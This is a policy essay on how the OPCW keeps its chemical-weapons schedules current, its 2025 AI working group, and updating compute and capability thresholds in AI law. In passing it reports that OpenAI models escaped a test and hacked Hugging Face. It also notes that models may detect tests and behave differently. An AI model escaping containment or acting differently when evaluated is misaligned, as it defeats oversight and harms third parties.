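The best-known demonstration of the danger appeared in March 2022, three months before the board's workshop. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues reported that a commercial drug-discovery model had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. Some were related to known chemical warfare agents. The working group called the study "widely cited" and took it as evidence that, in some configurations, such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous areas of chemistry.

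The study showed that a tool built to help patients could also be used to look for toxic molecules, a possibility that many developers of such tools may not have considered. It produced only predictions, so some of the molecules may be less toxic than estimated, and others may be impossible to make or may break down soon after being made. A weapon-maker would also have to produce a chemical in quantity without being poisoned, store it and spread it, and a high toxicity score does not help with any of these steps.

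The group said that making such agents has historically required practical experience of fixing failed reactions and scaling up successful ones, as well as access to precursors and specialised equipment. The 2022 study did not change most of these requirements. A new chemical would be attractive mainly because nobody was looking for it. Someone who only wants to kill has little use for one, since older agents are well documented and Syrian forces and others have used common industrial chemicals.

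Still, this reassurance may not last. Synthesis planning, remote laboratories and AI agents that pursue a goal over long periods each address part of what the 2022 study left out. The group gathered its evidence in 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then.

### The working group of 2025

The group had 15 members from 14 member states and a one-year mandate. Three of them sat on the board, including the chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting company Accenture. Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair. Other members worked for Google DeepMind, the AI chemistry company Chemical.AI, and CAS, the organisation that assigns registry numbers to chemicals. Two came from military institutions.

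The members heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from within the group and three from Secretariat staff. They divided the work among four subgroups. One studied synthesis and automated laboratories, and another studied the prediction of chemical properties and ways of combining readings from different sensors. The other two worked mainly on how AI could help the OPCW handle data and train inspectors. The whole group agreed on its findings by consensus.

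The group also used AI to write the report. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn members' contributions into draft text and keep successive drafts consistent, and members made the final decisions. An image generator produced first versions of some illustrations, which people then redrew. This gave the group some practical experience with the kind of assistant it later recommended, although drafting a report is much easier than judging whether a chemical is dangerous.

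### What the group recommended

The group sorted its recommendations under five headings, from monitoring to capacity building, but sorting them by purpose shows more clearly what it focused on.

| Main purpose | Number | What the group recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW's own use of AI | 8 | Process declarations with AI; look for other uses in verification; improve the identification of chemicals; hire AI specialists; train staff with extended reality; simulate plants and accidents; set up a secure chatbot; study the chemicals related to known warfare agents |
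| Misuse by others | 4 | Monitor automated laboratories; keep a list of companies offering synthesis planning software; build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; draw up a list of signs of misuse |
| General monitoring and cooperation | 4 | Keep following AI; strengthen ties with other organisations; train member states; pair states that have advanced AI capabilities with states that are developing them |

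The categories overlap a little. The training for member states would include how to recognise misuse, and the study of chemicals related to known agents is meant to prepare the OPCW for new threats. Even so, the group made twice as many recommendations about the OPCW's own use of AI as about misuse by others. This is partly because the group's mandate covered opportunities as well as risks, and partly because the OPCW can buy software for itself but has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

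The most detailed proposal concerns declarations. About 90 states submit them, in any of six languages, and they range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and staff type those declarations in by hand. As a result, the Secretariat has trouble searching its records for trends or contradictions, such as an export that one state reported but the importing state did not.

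The group proposed software that would scan the documents, translate them and extract the important figures. A person would check every record before approving it, and the software would leave the original unchanged, including any errors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is developing similar tools. The group advised starting with a small trial. Of all the group's proposals, this software may do the most for the existing schedules, because declarations ought to reveal mismatched reports of trade in listed chemicals, but it would not help with chemicals that states never have to declare.

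The recommendations on misuse are less concrete. The group suggested some possible signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions to a synthesis planning service, anonymous access for sensitive requests, or work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. National authorities would use a list of these signs, and the Secretariat might hold workshops to develop it.

But companies hold most of the evidence for such signs, and the group did not recommend that anyone require them to report it. Instead, the OPCW would "attempt to raise awareness" among them. Some planning tools are free to download and run on a user's own computer, where no company sees the questions. The OPCW cannot impose duties on software companies, but its members can, since the Convention already obliges them to enforce the ban on their own territory. The group could have suggested that governments do so.

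### Mapping unlisted chemicals without listing them

The group wrote that thousands of chemicals closely related to known warfare agents fall outside the current schedules and may be similarly lethal. It recommended that the Secretariat explore using AI tools to map these chemicals, estimate their properties and identify ways of making warfare agents from unlisted precursors.

The aim is to avoid a repeat of Salisbury, where the board had to collect basic facts about a nerve agent after the attack. With predictions, the OPCW could prepare detection methods and protective equipment in advance, "rather than waiting for a confirmed-use event to characterise the threat", as the group put it. Inspectors' databases could also include calculated measurements for chemicals that no laboratory has a sample of.

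Calculations might supply some of the missing data on the four entries that governments added in 2019. Keunhong Jeong, a member of the working group, had already co-written studies predicting the readings that new nerve agents would give on laboratory instruments. Some board members had doubted some of these studies in 2019 and wanted such methods checked. The working group wanted this too, and suggested that the OPCW's designated laboratories help test any model against reference standards. These checks need real measurements, so even with AI, governments still need to share the data they have.

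The group came close to discussing changes to the schedules only once, in its chapter on prediction, where it wrote that these methods could identify chemicals that "may warrant consideration in future amendments to the Annex on Chemicals". None of the 16 recommendations addresses this.

There are good reasons not to add AI-predicted molecules to the schedules. A prediction is weak evidence for a treaty amendment, and listing many molecules that nobody has made would burden companies and customs officers for uncertain benefit. Publishing the most worrying predictions would also point potential weapon-makers to those molecules.

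The group also had a narrower reason. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation of the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif described the group's approach as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the Director-General and member states. Its mandate did not include the question of amending the schedules.

That reason is less convincing than the others. The board is also a scientific body, and in 2018 it suggested that governments consider reviewing the schedules, without proposing any particular chemical. The AI group could have repeated the suggestion with a stronger argument, since it had just described software that can search for unlisted chemicals faster than any committee can discuss them. The schedules can also cover chemicals that nobody has made yet, because several entries define whole families.

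It was prudent not to recommend amendments based on predictions. But the recommendation leaves out who may see the results, how the Secretariat should protect them, and what it should do if one unlisted chemical looks especially dangerous. Before 2018 the board could say that it had too little information about new nerve agents. If the mapping works, the Secretariat could have such information but no agreed way to act on it.

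A modest procedure would have helped. For instance, the Secretariat could confidentially brief governments on chemicals whose predicted properties a designated laboratory had checked, and let them decide whether to propose anything. This would keep science separate from politics, as the group wanted.

### Filters and tests for AI models

The schedules may also affect what AI companies block. The group said that providers of chemical design tools could check who their users are and what they want, filter out requests to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release.

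The schedules are an obvious starting point for a company deciding what its filter should recognise, because they are public and precise and almost every government has accepted them. But a filter that recognised only listed chemicals would miss any that the schedules omit. A much broader filter would obstruct chemists working on pesticides and medicines, some of which resemble warfare agents. The general purpose criterion avoids this problem in law because it depends on what a chemical is for, but software usually has to rely on what the user says about that.

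The group took the idea of "red-flag" tests from a 2025 paper on biological AI models by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, and wrote that comparable methods "may be relevant" to companies offering synthesis planning tools. The group's chapter on synthesis and misuse gives no results from tests of general-purpose models on chemical weapons. The omission is notable because the group knew that AI companies were worried about such models. It described the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and identified the design of chemical weapons as a central concern there.

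The Forum deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, as many governments do. The grouping is convenient, but it can hide how much attention each kind of weapon gets. A developer could report testing a model for all four when most of the questions were about biology. There is a case for putting biology first, since a contagious disease, unlike a chemical, can spread around the world. But chemical weapons have killed people in Syria and England within the past ten years or so, and a test designed around viruses will not show much about whether a model can help someone through a difficult synthesis.

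The OPCW could help fill this gap. It has contact with designated laboratories and with scientists who understand which steps in making a weapon are hard, and therefore which kinds of help from a model would matter. The group thought the OPCW could contribute to certification standards for preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry, but did not make this a recommendation or propose that the OPCW help write or review safety tests.

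### After the report

CBW Events' catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report to 3 March 2026 and lists an OPCW press release of 11 March calling it a "landmark". The Executive Council was meeting that week, with emerging technologies on its agenda. The European Union (2026), which had helped to pay for the group, welcomed the board's and the Secretariat's work on the risks and opportunities of AI. Thirteen other countries, including Norway and Ukraine, aligned themselves with its statement.

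Arias had been enthusiastic about AI. In a June 2025 reply to the board, which the OPCW published, he wrote that AI was "redefining the boundaries of scientific discovery" and cited its part in the 2024 Nobel Prizes for chemistry and physics. At the board's session two months earlier, he had called AI a priority but encouraged members to keep a broad perspective, according to the OPCW (2025).

As of early December 2026, no Director-General appears to have published a reply to the group's 2026 report. Under the group's mandate, the board and the Director-General were to review its work after the first year and decide whether it should continue. Sabrina Dallafior, who did not commission the report, has since succeeded Arias and now largely decides which recommendations to fund and whether to convene another group. The group advised the OPCW not to rely on a single study. It suggested regular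 assessments by staff, expert meetings or smaller groups within the board, and left the choice open.

A four-day workshop on AI in chemical safety and security opened in Hangzhou, China, on 1 September 2026, with nearly 50 participants from 31 countries, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods for global* (2026). The programme included lectures, tabletop exercises and site visits. China had also hosted the working group's second meeting, in Shanghai in June 2025.

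At the opening, Xie Yuansheng, a Chinese vice-minister of industry, offered to help develop AI tools that all countries could use to carry out the Convention, and to help developing countries learn the skills needed. The offer is close to the working group's recommendations on training and on pairing states with different levels of AI expertise. It does not require states to agree on which chemicals belong on a list, and Xinhua's account of the opening does not mention the schedules.

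## Does this kind of review keep the schedules current?

Governments have changed the schedules once in the 29 years since the Convention entered into force, when they added four entries in 2019. How bad that is depends on whether "current" means that the ban covers new chemicals, that inspectors can recognise them, or that the schedules name them. The ban has kept up, inspectors have slowly improved, and the schedules have fallen behind.

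The board deserves little credit for the ban, because the negotiators wrote the general purpose criterion before the board existed. Scientific review is still of some use, because member states can disagree about what counts as a permitted purpose. They needed the 2021 decision to rule out police use of CNS-acting aerosols.

Whether anyone recognizes an unlisted agent depends on the setting. The OPCW reported the identity of the unlisted Salisbury agent on 12 April 2018, 39 days after the attack, according to the 2019 scheduling decision published by the Government of Canada. So good laboratories can identify a nerve agent outside the schedules when they have a sample and a strong reason to look. But inspectors on a routine visit have no victims to alert them, and they rely on the reference library in their instrument.

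### Why old lists may do little harm

The best reason not to worry is that science has changed the early part of weapons development more than the rest. In 2002 the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry reviewed new research for the OPCW, and the board drew on this review in the OPCW's 2003 report. It found that chemists could make and test new compounds much faster than before, which might considerably shorten the search for a new agent. But turning a toxic chemical into an effective weapon had become only slightly easier. So many toxic chemicals also already existed outside the schedules that a few more did not significantly change the situation.

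In the OPCW's 2012 report, the board took a similar view of drug companies' databases. The databases had grown from thousands of compounds to millions, but most of the newer results came from test-tube experiments, which may not show how a chemical affects a living body. The board thought the large databases posed no greater risk than the small ones had. It also repeated its view that developing a new compound into a weapon would take a major covert programme.

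AI-assisted discovery has weakened the point about databases, since software can now search them for toxic compounds. The point about covert programmes has held up better, because a state that runs one is already breaking the ban, and adding its new agent to a schedule will not make it declare the agent.

Less capable attackers may not need a new agent. The board noted in 2003 that someone who fills a weapon for immediate use does not need a chemical that stores well, so even chemicals that would not normally seem a risk could become one. Governments cannot address this by adding newly discovered chemicals to the schedules, and many of the older chemicals are sold in large quantities for peaceful uses.

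Listing a chemical also creates work for companies, which have to check their products against each new entry, and for officials, who have to process the declarations. It would affect a great many legitimate users if the chemical were a common medicine, but almost none if it were a nerve agent that nobody sells.

The last objection is that weapon-makers can learn something from a schedule entry. Governments can limit what they reveal by defining a family of chemicals without saying which members they fear most.

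### The OPCW's own doubts

The OPCW's papers give several reasons for concern. In 2003, the board warned that unlisted chemicals could take the OPCW by surprise. It also judged that the inspection system at that time could not detect a violation that used them, "perhaps with the exception of challenge inspection".

The Director-General's remark that verification could be "blinded" to such agents supports the same conclusion. A government deciding whether to break the treaty will consider its chances of being caught as well as what the ban covers.

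In 2012, the board called it a weakness that inspectors could not test for unlisted chemicals on site. Inspectors were supposed to send samples to designated laboratories instead, but the proficiency tests for those laboratories did not cover unlisted or novel toxic chemicals either. The board recommended that the Secretariat work out what to do if somebody had clearly used a poison but no listed chemical was found, which is roughly what happened in Salisbury in 2018.

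The schedules also affect rules that the OPCW does not enforce itself. For example, Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* law defines a "facility" as equipment through which scheduled chemicals would pass at some stage of production. A plant that made only an unlisted agent would therefore not count as a facility, although making the agent as a weapon would still breach the Convention. The United Nations notes that the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members also depend on the schedules.

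Governments can control more than the schedules require. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls, has its own list, which includes precursors outside the schedules. But if a country simply copies the treaty's lists into its laws, those laws will be as out of date as the lists.

The case for listing a nerve agent with no peaceful use is strong, because listing places almost no burden on industry and brings the agent under declarations, production limits and trade controls. The case is much weaker for toxic industrial chemicals and medicines, where helping inspectors recognise the chemical would often be more useful than requiring companies and officials to declare it.

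### Adding measurements instead of names

The OPCW can improve recognition of chemicals without changing the treaty by adding data to its Central Analytical Database. Laboratories in member states measure a chemical and send in the results. A Validation Group set up by the Director-General checks the data, and the Director-General forwards the approved lists to the Executive Council. If the Council agrees, inspectors can load the data onto their instruments. The OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025) traces this procedure to a December 1997 decision of the Conference. The Council can also remove data, as it did in July 2025.

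By April 2000, the board had recommended adding certain unlisted chemicals. These included breakdown products, which can show that a listed agent was once present, and the contents of old weapons. In 2003 it also proposed adding data on unlisted chemicals that could themselves be used as weapons. All member states would have access to the data, but it would otherwise stay confidential to avoid alerting terrorists or states outside the treaty.

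This was a sensible but partial answer to the fear of spreading knowledge. Information available to every member of the Convention is not very secure, and a government that wanted to protect its intelligence sources might still withhold its measurements.

The Director-General readily supported adding chemicals closely related to those in the schedules. Potential new agents needed "careful consideration", and the Director-General suggested that governments submit data on them for the Council to consider.

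By 2012 the database had grown considerably, but the board had noticed that inspectors could use only the data the Council had approved, while the Secretariat was sending all validated data to the designated laboratories. If the Council deferred a decision, a laboratory might be able to identify a chemical that inspectors at the plant could not.

The breakthrough for unlisted chemicals seems to have come in October 2017, more than 17 years after the board's advice of April 2000. The Council had discussed the matter at earlier sessions, and the proposal carried a document number from its March session. A second revision appeared on 11 October, and the Council approved the data two days later, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2017).

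Under a condition of the approval that still applies, inspectors may use data on unlisted chemicals during an inspection only if the inspected state agrees (OPCW, 2024). The rule helps companies keep their trade secrets, but it also allows a state with something to hide to refuse. A refusal might arouse suspicion, though the government could say that it was protecting its industry.

Since 2017 the Council has approved further batches fairly quickly.

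| Council decision on unlisted chemicals | Latest validated list sent to the Director-General | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW, July 2019 | 8 April 2019 | 3 months |
| OPCW, March 2021 | 16 December 2020 | 3 months |
| OPCW, March 2023 | 21 October 2022 | 5 months |
| OPCW, March 2024 | 9 October 2023 | 5 months |
| OPCW, October 2024 | 10 May 2024 | 5 months |

These waits exclude the time a laboratory needs to make the measurements and the Validation Group needs to check them. Some data also waited longer than the table shows. The batch approved in March 2021 included a list from October 2019, which had waited about 17 months.

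Even so, this is much faster than changing a schedule. On the first day of its July 2025 session, the Council approved new data on both listed and unlisted chemicals, two months after the Director-General submitted it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025).

In the OPCW's 2023 report, the board said the database should be "as comprehensive as possible" and asked for data on riot control agents, CNS-acting chemicals, the agents added to the schedules in 2019, and the precursors of those agents. A chemical can therefore be in a schedule before the database has the measurements needed to recognise it. Inspectors may also have measurements for a chemical that no schedule names.

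Better instruments might eventually reduce this dependence on stored measurements. In 2023 the board asked the OPCW Laboratory to find out whether high-resolution instruments, which weigh molecular fragments very precisely, could identify scheduled chemicals without a reference sample. For now, the database is limited by the measurements laboratories are willing and able to provide.

Unlike scheduling a chemical, adding its measurements also does not oblige anyone to declare it, limit how much a state may hold or restrict trade. The measurements help inspectors who are already at the right site, with a sample and permission to look.

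Another approach relies less on naming chemicals. In 2003 the board suggested that inspectors at plants making unlisted organic chemicals should focus more on what the equipment could do and less on auditing quantities. They would walk through the plant, talk to staff and look for features such as remote operation and strong containment. The board also wanted the OPCW to choose these plants by risk instead of simply inspecting more of them.

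An inspector assessing a plant's capabilities does not need to know the name of the latest nerve agent. But the board observed in the same report that ordinary plants were acquiring similar safety features, while some of the old signs of hazardous production were disappearing. Judging a plant by its capabilities therefore takes skilled inspectors with recent industry experience and a good method for choosing sites.

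### Where the delay comes from

A new agent can be left off the schedules because nobody notices it, the evidence is missing, scientists give weak advice, or governments do not act. The Novichok case went wrong mainly at the stages that governments control.

| Step | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The board discussed the agents in 2011, after Mirzayanov's book of 2008 | About 3 years |
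| Evidence | The board asked for data on new agents in 2003 and for data on the listed ones in 2025 | 22 years, with gaps remaining |
| Advice | The board answered the Director-General's questions in 2018 | 2 months |
| Proposal | No government proposed a change between the board's 2011 discussion and October 2018 | 7½ years |
| Decision | The joint proposal went from submission to entry into force | 600 days |

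About 110 months passed between the board's discussion in April 2011 and the new entries taking effect in June 2020. For 90 of those months, there was no proposal to consider. The search for evidence has lasted even longer and continues, but once governments wanted to list the agents, it did not stop them.

The board advised quickly when asked a precise question and slowly otherwise. It took 15 years to go from calling amendment impractical to suggesting a general review of the schedules. Even clear advice, such as its advice on salts and its suggestion of a review, has not been enough on its own to keep the schedules current.

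Governments may have decided that the schedules are good enough, which would be defensible given how broad the ban is and how little some additions would achieve. But they seldom record such a decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether they considered a change and rejected it, could not agree on one, or never considered one. The board also cannot tell whether it should supply better evidence or drop the subject.

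### Money and staff

Listing a chemical takes much less work and money than being able to detect it. Laboratories must make reference measurements, the Secretariat must train and equip inspectors, and someone must fund the workshops where experts share data.

A lack of money has delayed this work before. In 2003 the Director-General had still not set up a group on analysing samples from victims, partly because of the OPCW's "recent financial difficulties". The Director-General also admitted that training had received too little attention and funding, and warned that inspectors from industry would fall further behind on new technology the longer they stayed at the OPCW. In 2012 the board said the network of designated laboratories was costly to build and maintain, and asked for money to practise sending samples to them.

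The OPCW is now in a more serious crisis. In November 2026 Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the main cause was the failure of the United States, the largest contributor, to pay its full share for 2026. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the OPCW might also have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

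The dispute had been building for at least a month. In October, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had put critical work at risk by halting funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A few days earlier, Stricker (2026) had pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself credited two agencies facing funding limits with directly advancing American security.

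A budget crisis is likely to worsen the existing shortage of evidence, though governments can still propose new entries. The proposed workshop on the chemicals added in 2019 would probably depend on donations, and the United States has been one of the board's donors. If the Secretariat has to choose between removing old munitions in Syria and organising a workshop on missing data, it will probably put the munitions first, and rightly so.

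More money would not have got the Novichoks listed earlier, though. Governments could already propose adding them through an existing procedure, and the Secretariat managed to process the proposals once they arrived.

### Would reform help?

Five years between reviews is a long time in a field such as AI, but the board already meets every year, and the Director-General can ask it a question at any time. More frequent reviews would probably have made little difference in the Novichok case, because governments were not using the advice they already had.

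A regular decision by governments would probably do more. Every five years, for instance, they could record whether they accept, reject or postpone each of the board's suggestions on the schedules. This would also let states that prefer the present lists explain why.

A compulsory review could become another occasion for political conflict. The negotiations of 2018 and 2019 showed that a technical proposal can easily turn into an argument about who developed which weapon. States might also use a general review to try to remove or weaken entries they find inconvenient. Members would need to agree that existing entries stay in force unless they decide otherwise.

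Wider entries would mean fewer updates. Costanzi and Koblentz have argued for controlling the Novichoks and their precursors as families instead of listing them one by one. The two decisions of 2019 named eight individual chemicals, but the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals, according to NACWC. Most of these fall under entries that define whole families, which cover new members without a treaty amendment.

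However, broad definitions can catch the wrong things, as the board's first definition of ricin did. A family entry is also harder for a customs officer to apply than a name or registry number. The OPCW now has an online version of its handbook with better search tools, but it covers chemicals that states have already declared, so it is of limited help with a new one. Wider entries make the most sense for families in which every known member is highly toxic and none has a commercial use.

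The most ambitious reform would let the board itself propose changes to the schedules to governments. No country would then have to start a dispute or reveal that its spies had found something. This would address the longest delay in the Novichok case more directly than extra meetings would.

It might also make the board less useful. Governments would care much more about who sat on it, and members with jobs in defence laboratories could be pressured by their own governments. The board works by consensus, so a single member might be able to block a proposal that involved their own country. Scientists are also less able than governments to judge whether the benefits of listing a chemical justify the cost to industry or the risk of drawing attention to it.

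A more modest change would let the board ask the Executive Council, in confidence if necessary, to consider a particular chemical or family of chemicals, and require the Council to reply by a fixed date. Governments would keep the final decision. The board would still need evidence, and under its present standards it might not have made such a request about the Novichoks in 2012. But it could have asked the Council whether members had information that would justify one, and the Council would have had to reply.

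## Which AI thresholds need updating, and who can update them now?

Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to keep their own hazard lists, and many of the entries are numerical thresholds. An AI threshold is a figure or test result above which a model or its developer faces extra duties. The usual figure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A Schedule 1 nerve agent remains as toxic as it was when governments listed it, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. A model trained in 2026 with 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) can do far more than one trained with the same number in 2023.

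### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The model then counts as having systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers.

A model above the compute threshold is only presumed to fall under the full set of duties. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, after weighing criteria such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. A model just below the threshold can therefore still face the full set of duties, whereas the Schedule 1 rules don't cover a nerve agent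 just outside a schedule entry until governments change the entry.

The Commission can also change the number. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. The Commission holds this power for renewable five-year periods, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke it.

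A scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission chooses the members, who must be independent of AI developers, and in 2025 it invited applications for 60 places. The panel can help develop ways to measure capabilities and advise on which models pose systemic risk. It can also send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete danger across the EU. The alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model, but it lets scientists open a case about a particular model, and the OPCW's board has no equivalent power over a particular chemical.

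### California and New York

California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, this total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A developer of such a model has more duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

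The department must review these definitions every year and recommend to the legislature whether to change them. It must consider how well they match the technology, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and align them with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that let developers work out before training whether the law will apply to them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and no end date for the reviews.

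California has twice considered giving officials the power to update the definition themselves. Under SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have updated it by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power. Legislators replaced it with the department's yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

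This makes a difference of about a year or more. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January and that an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. If the department recommends a new figure on 1 January 2027 and legislators adopt it that year, it will normally apply from January 2028.

A hacking incident has meanwhile done more than scheduled reviews to get SB 53 reconsidered. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November Governor Newsom published recommendations for mandatory standards,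 independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These main proposals would considerably widen the state's powers but leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used a different test, which combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million. The amendments also set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report annually. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating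 the Frontier* (2026).

### Developers' own thresholds

Many developers also set thresholds based on what a model can do. They specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, a developer might ask novices to work through a simulated project, some with the model and some without it, and compare how far they get.

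A capability threshold goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because helping a novice make a weapon is as dangerous in 2026 as it was in 2023, however little computing the model needed. The tests for that capability still go out of date, because the questions may become too easy for newer models, or a model may detect a test and behave differently.

Each company can revise its own thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, review them at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days. But the state does not approve the thresholds, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to relax them. OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Newsom's recommendation that the state set baseline standards addresses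 this problem.

| Threshold | Present test | Who can change it | Who advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Scientific panel |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | State legislature | Department of Technology |
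| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, with a revenue test of $500 million | State legislature | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Developers' frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | The developer | Staff and outside experts the developer chooses |

### Why a compute threshold ages

Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more of it has usually produced a more capable model. But compute is an input, and better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less of it.

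*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the results of many AI tests on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a little over 15 months. A capability that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would need only 10^25 by mid-April 2027. By January 2028, when a change to the law might first apply, it would need less than 3 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold.

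The sixfold figure is an average and won't fit every model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Small models may therefore catch up more slowly than the formula implies. But even half the estimated rate, a threefold gain every year, would soon make a fixed threshold out of date.

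Evidence from one leading company suggests that California's threshold is already out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic employee clarified that this count included reinforcement learning. California counts it too, so most of these models would fall below its definition of a frontier model. Another commenter replied that the company's largest models may still have used more than 10^26.

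A developer with one model that used more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer, so SB 53 would not necessarily stop applying to Anthropic. But some duties, such as publishing a report before release, apply model by model. A company whose best models all used fewer operations than that could be outside the law altogether.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. This is awkward for the department, which is supposed to favour definitions that outsiders can verify. If independent researchers misjudge a company's compute, the state has to rely on the company's figures or get access to its records.

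An outdated threshold may need to be raised or lowered. California's department must keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", and Kaplan's figures support lowering the number. But if companies use much more compute, 10^26 operations could become ordinary, and the number would have to rise to single out the leaders. A government worried about one danger, such as help with chemical weapons, would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. It would then regulate more and more small developers, many of whose models would have nothing to do with chemistry. The revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties, but it would miss a dangerous model from a small company.

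### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

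OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on 22 November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set further limits in the same way.

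Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So far the proposal has a unit of measurement, but no threshold and nobody responsible for updating one.

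Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a sentence equally well, but one company divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, the second company's loss per token will be a third lower. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but companies also test their models on different texts. A common test text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it well without being more capable.

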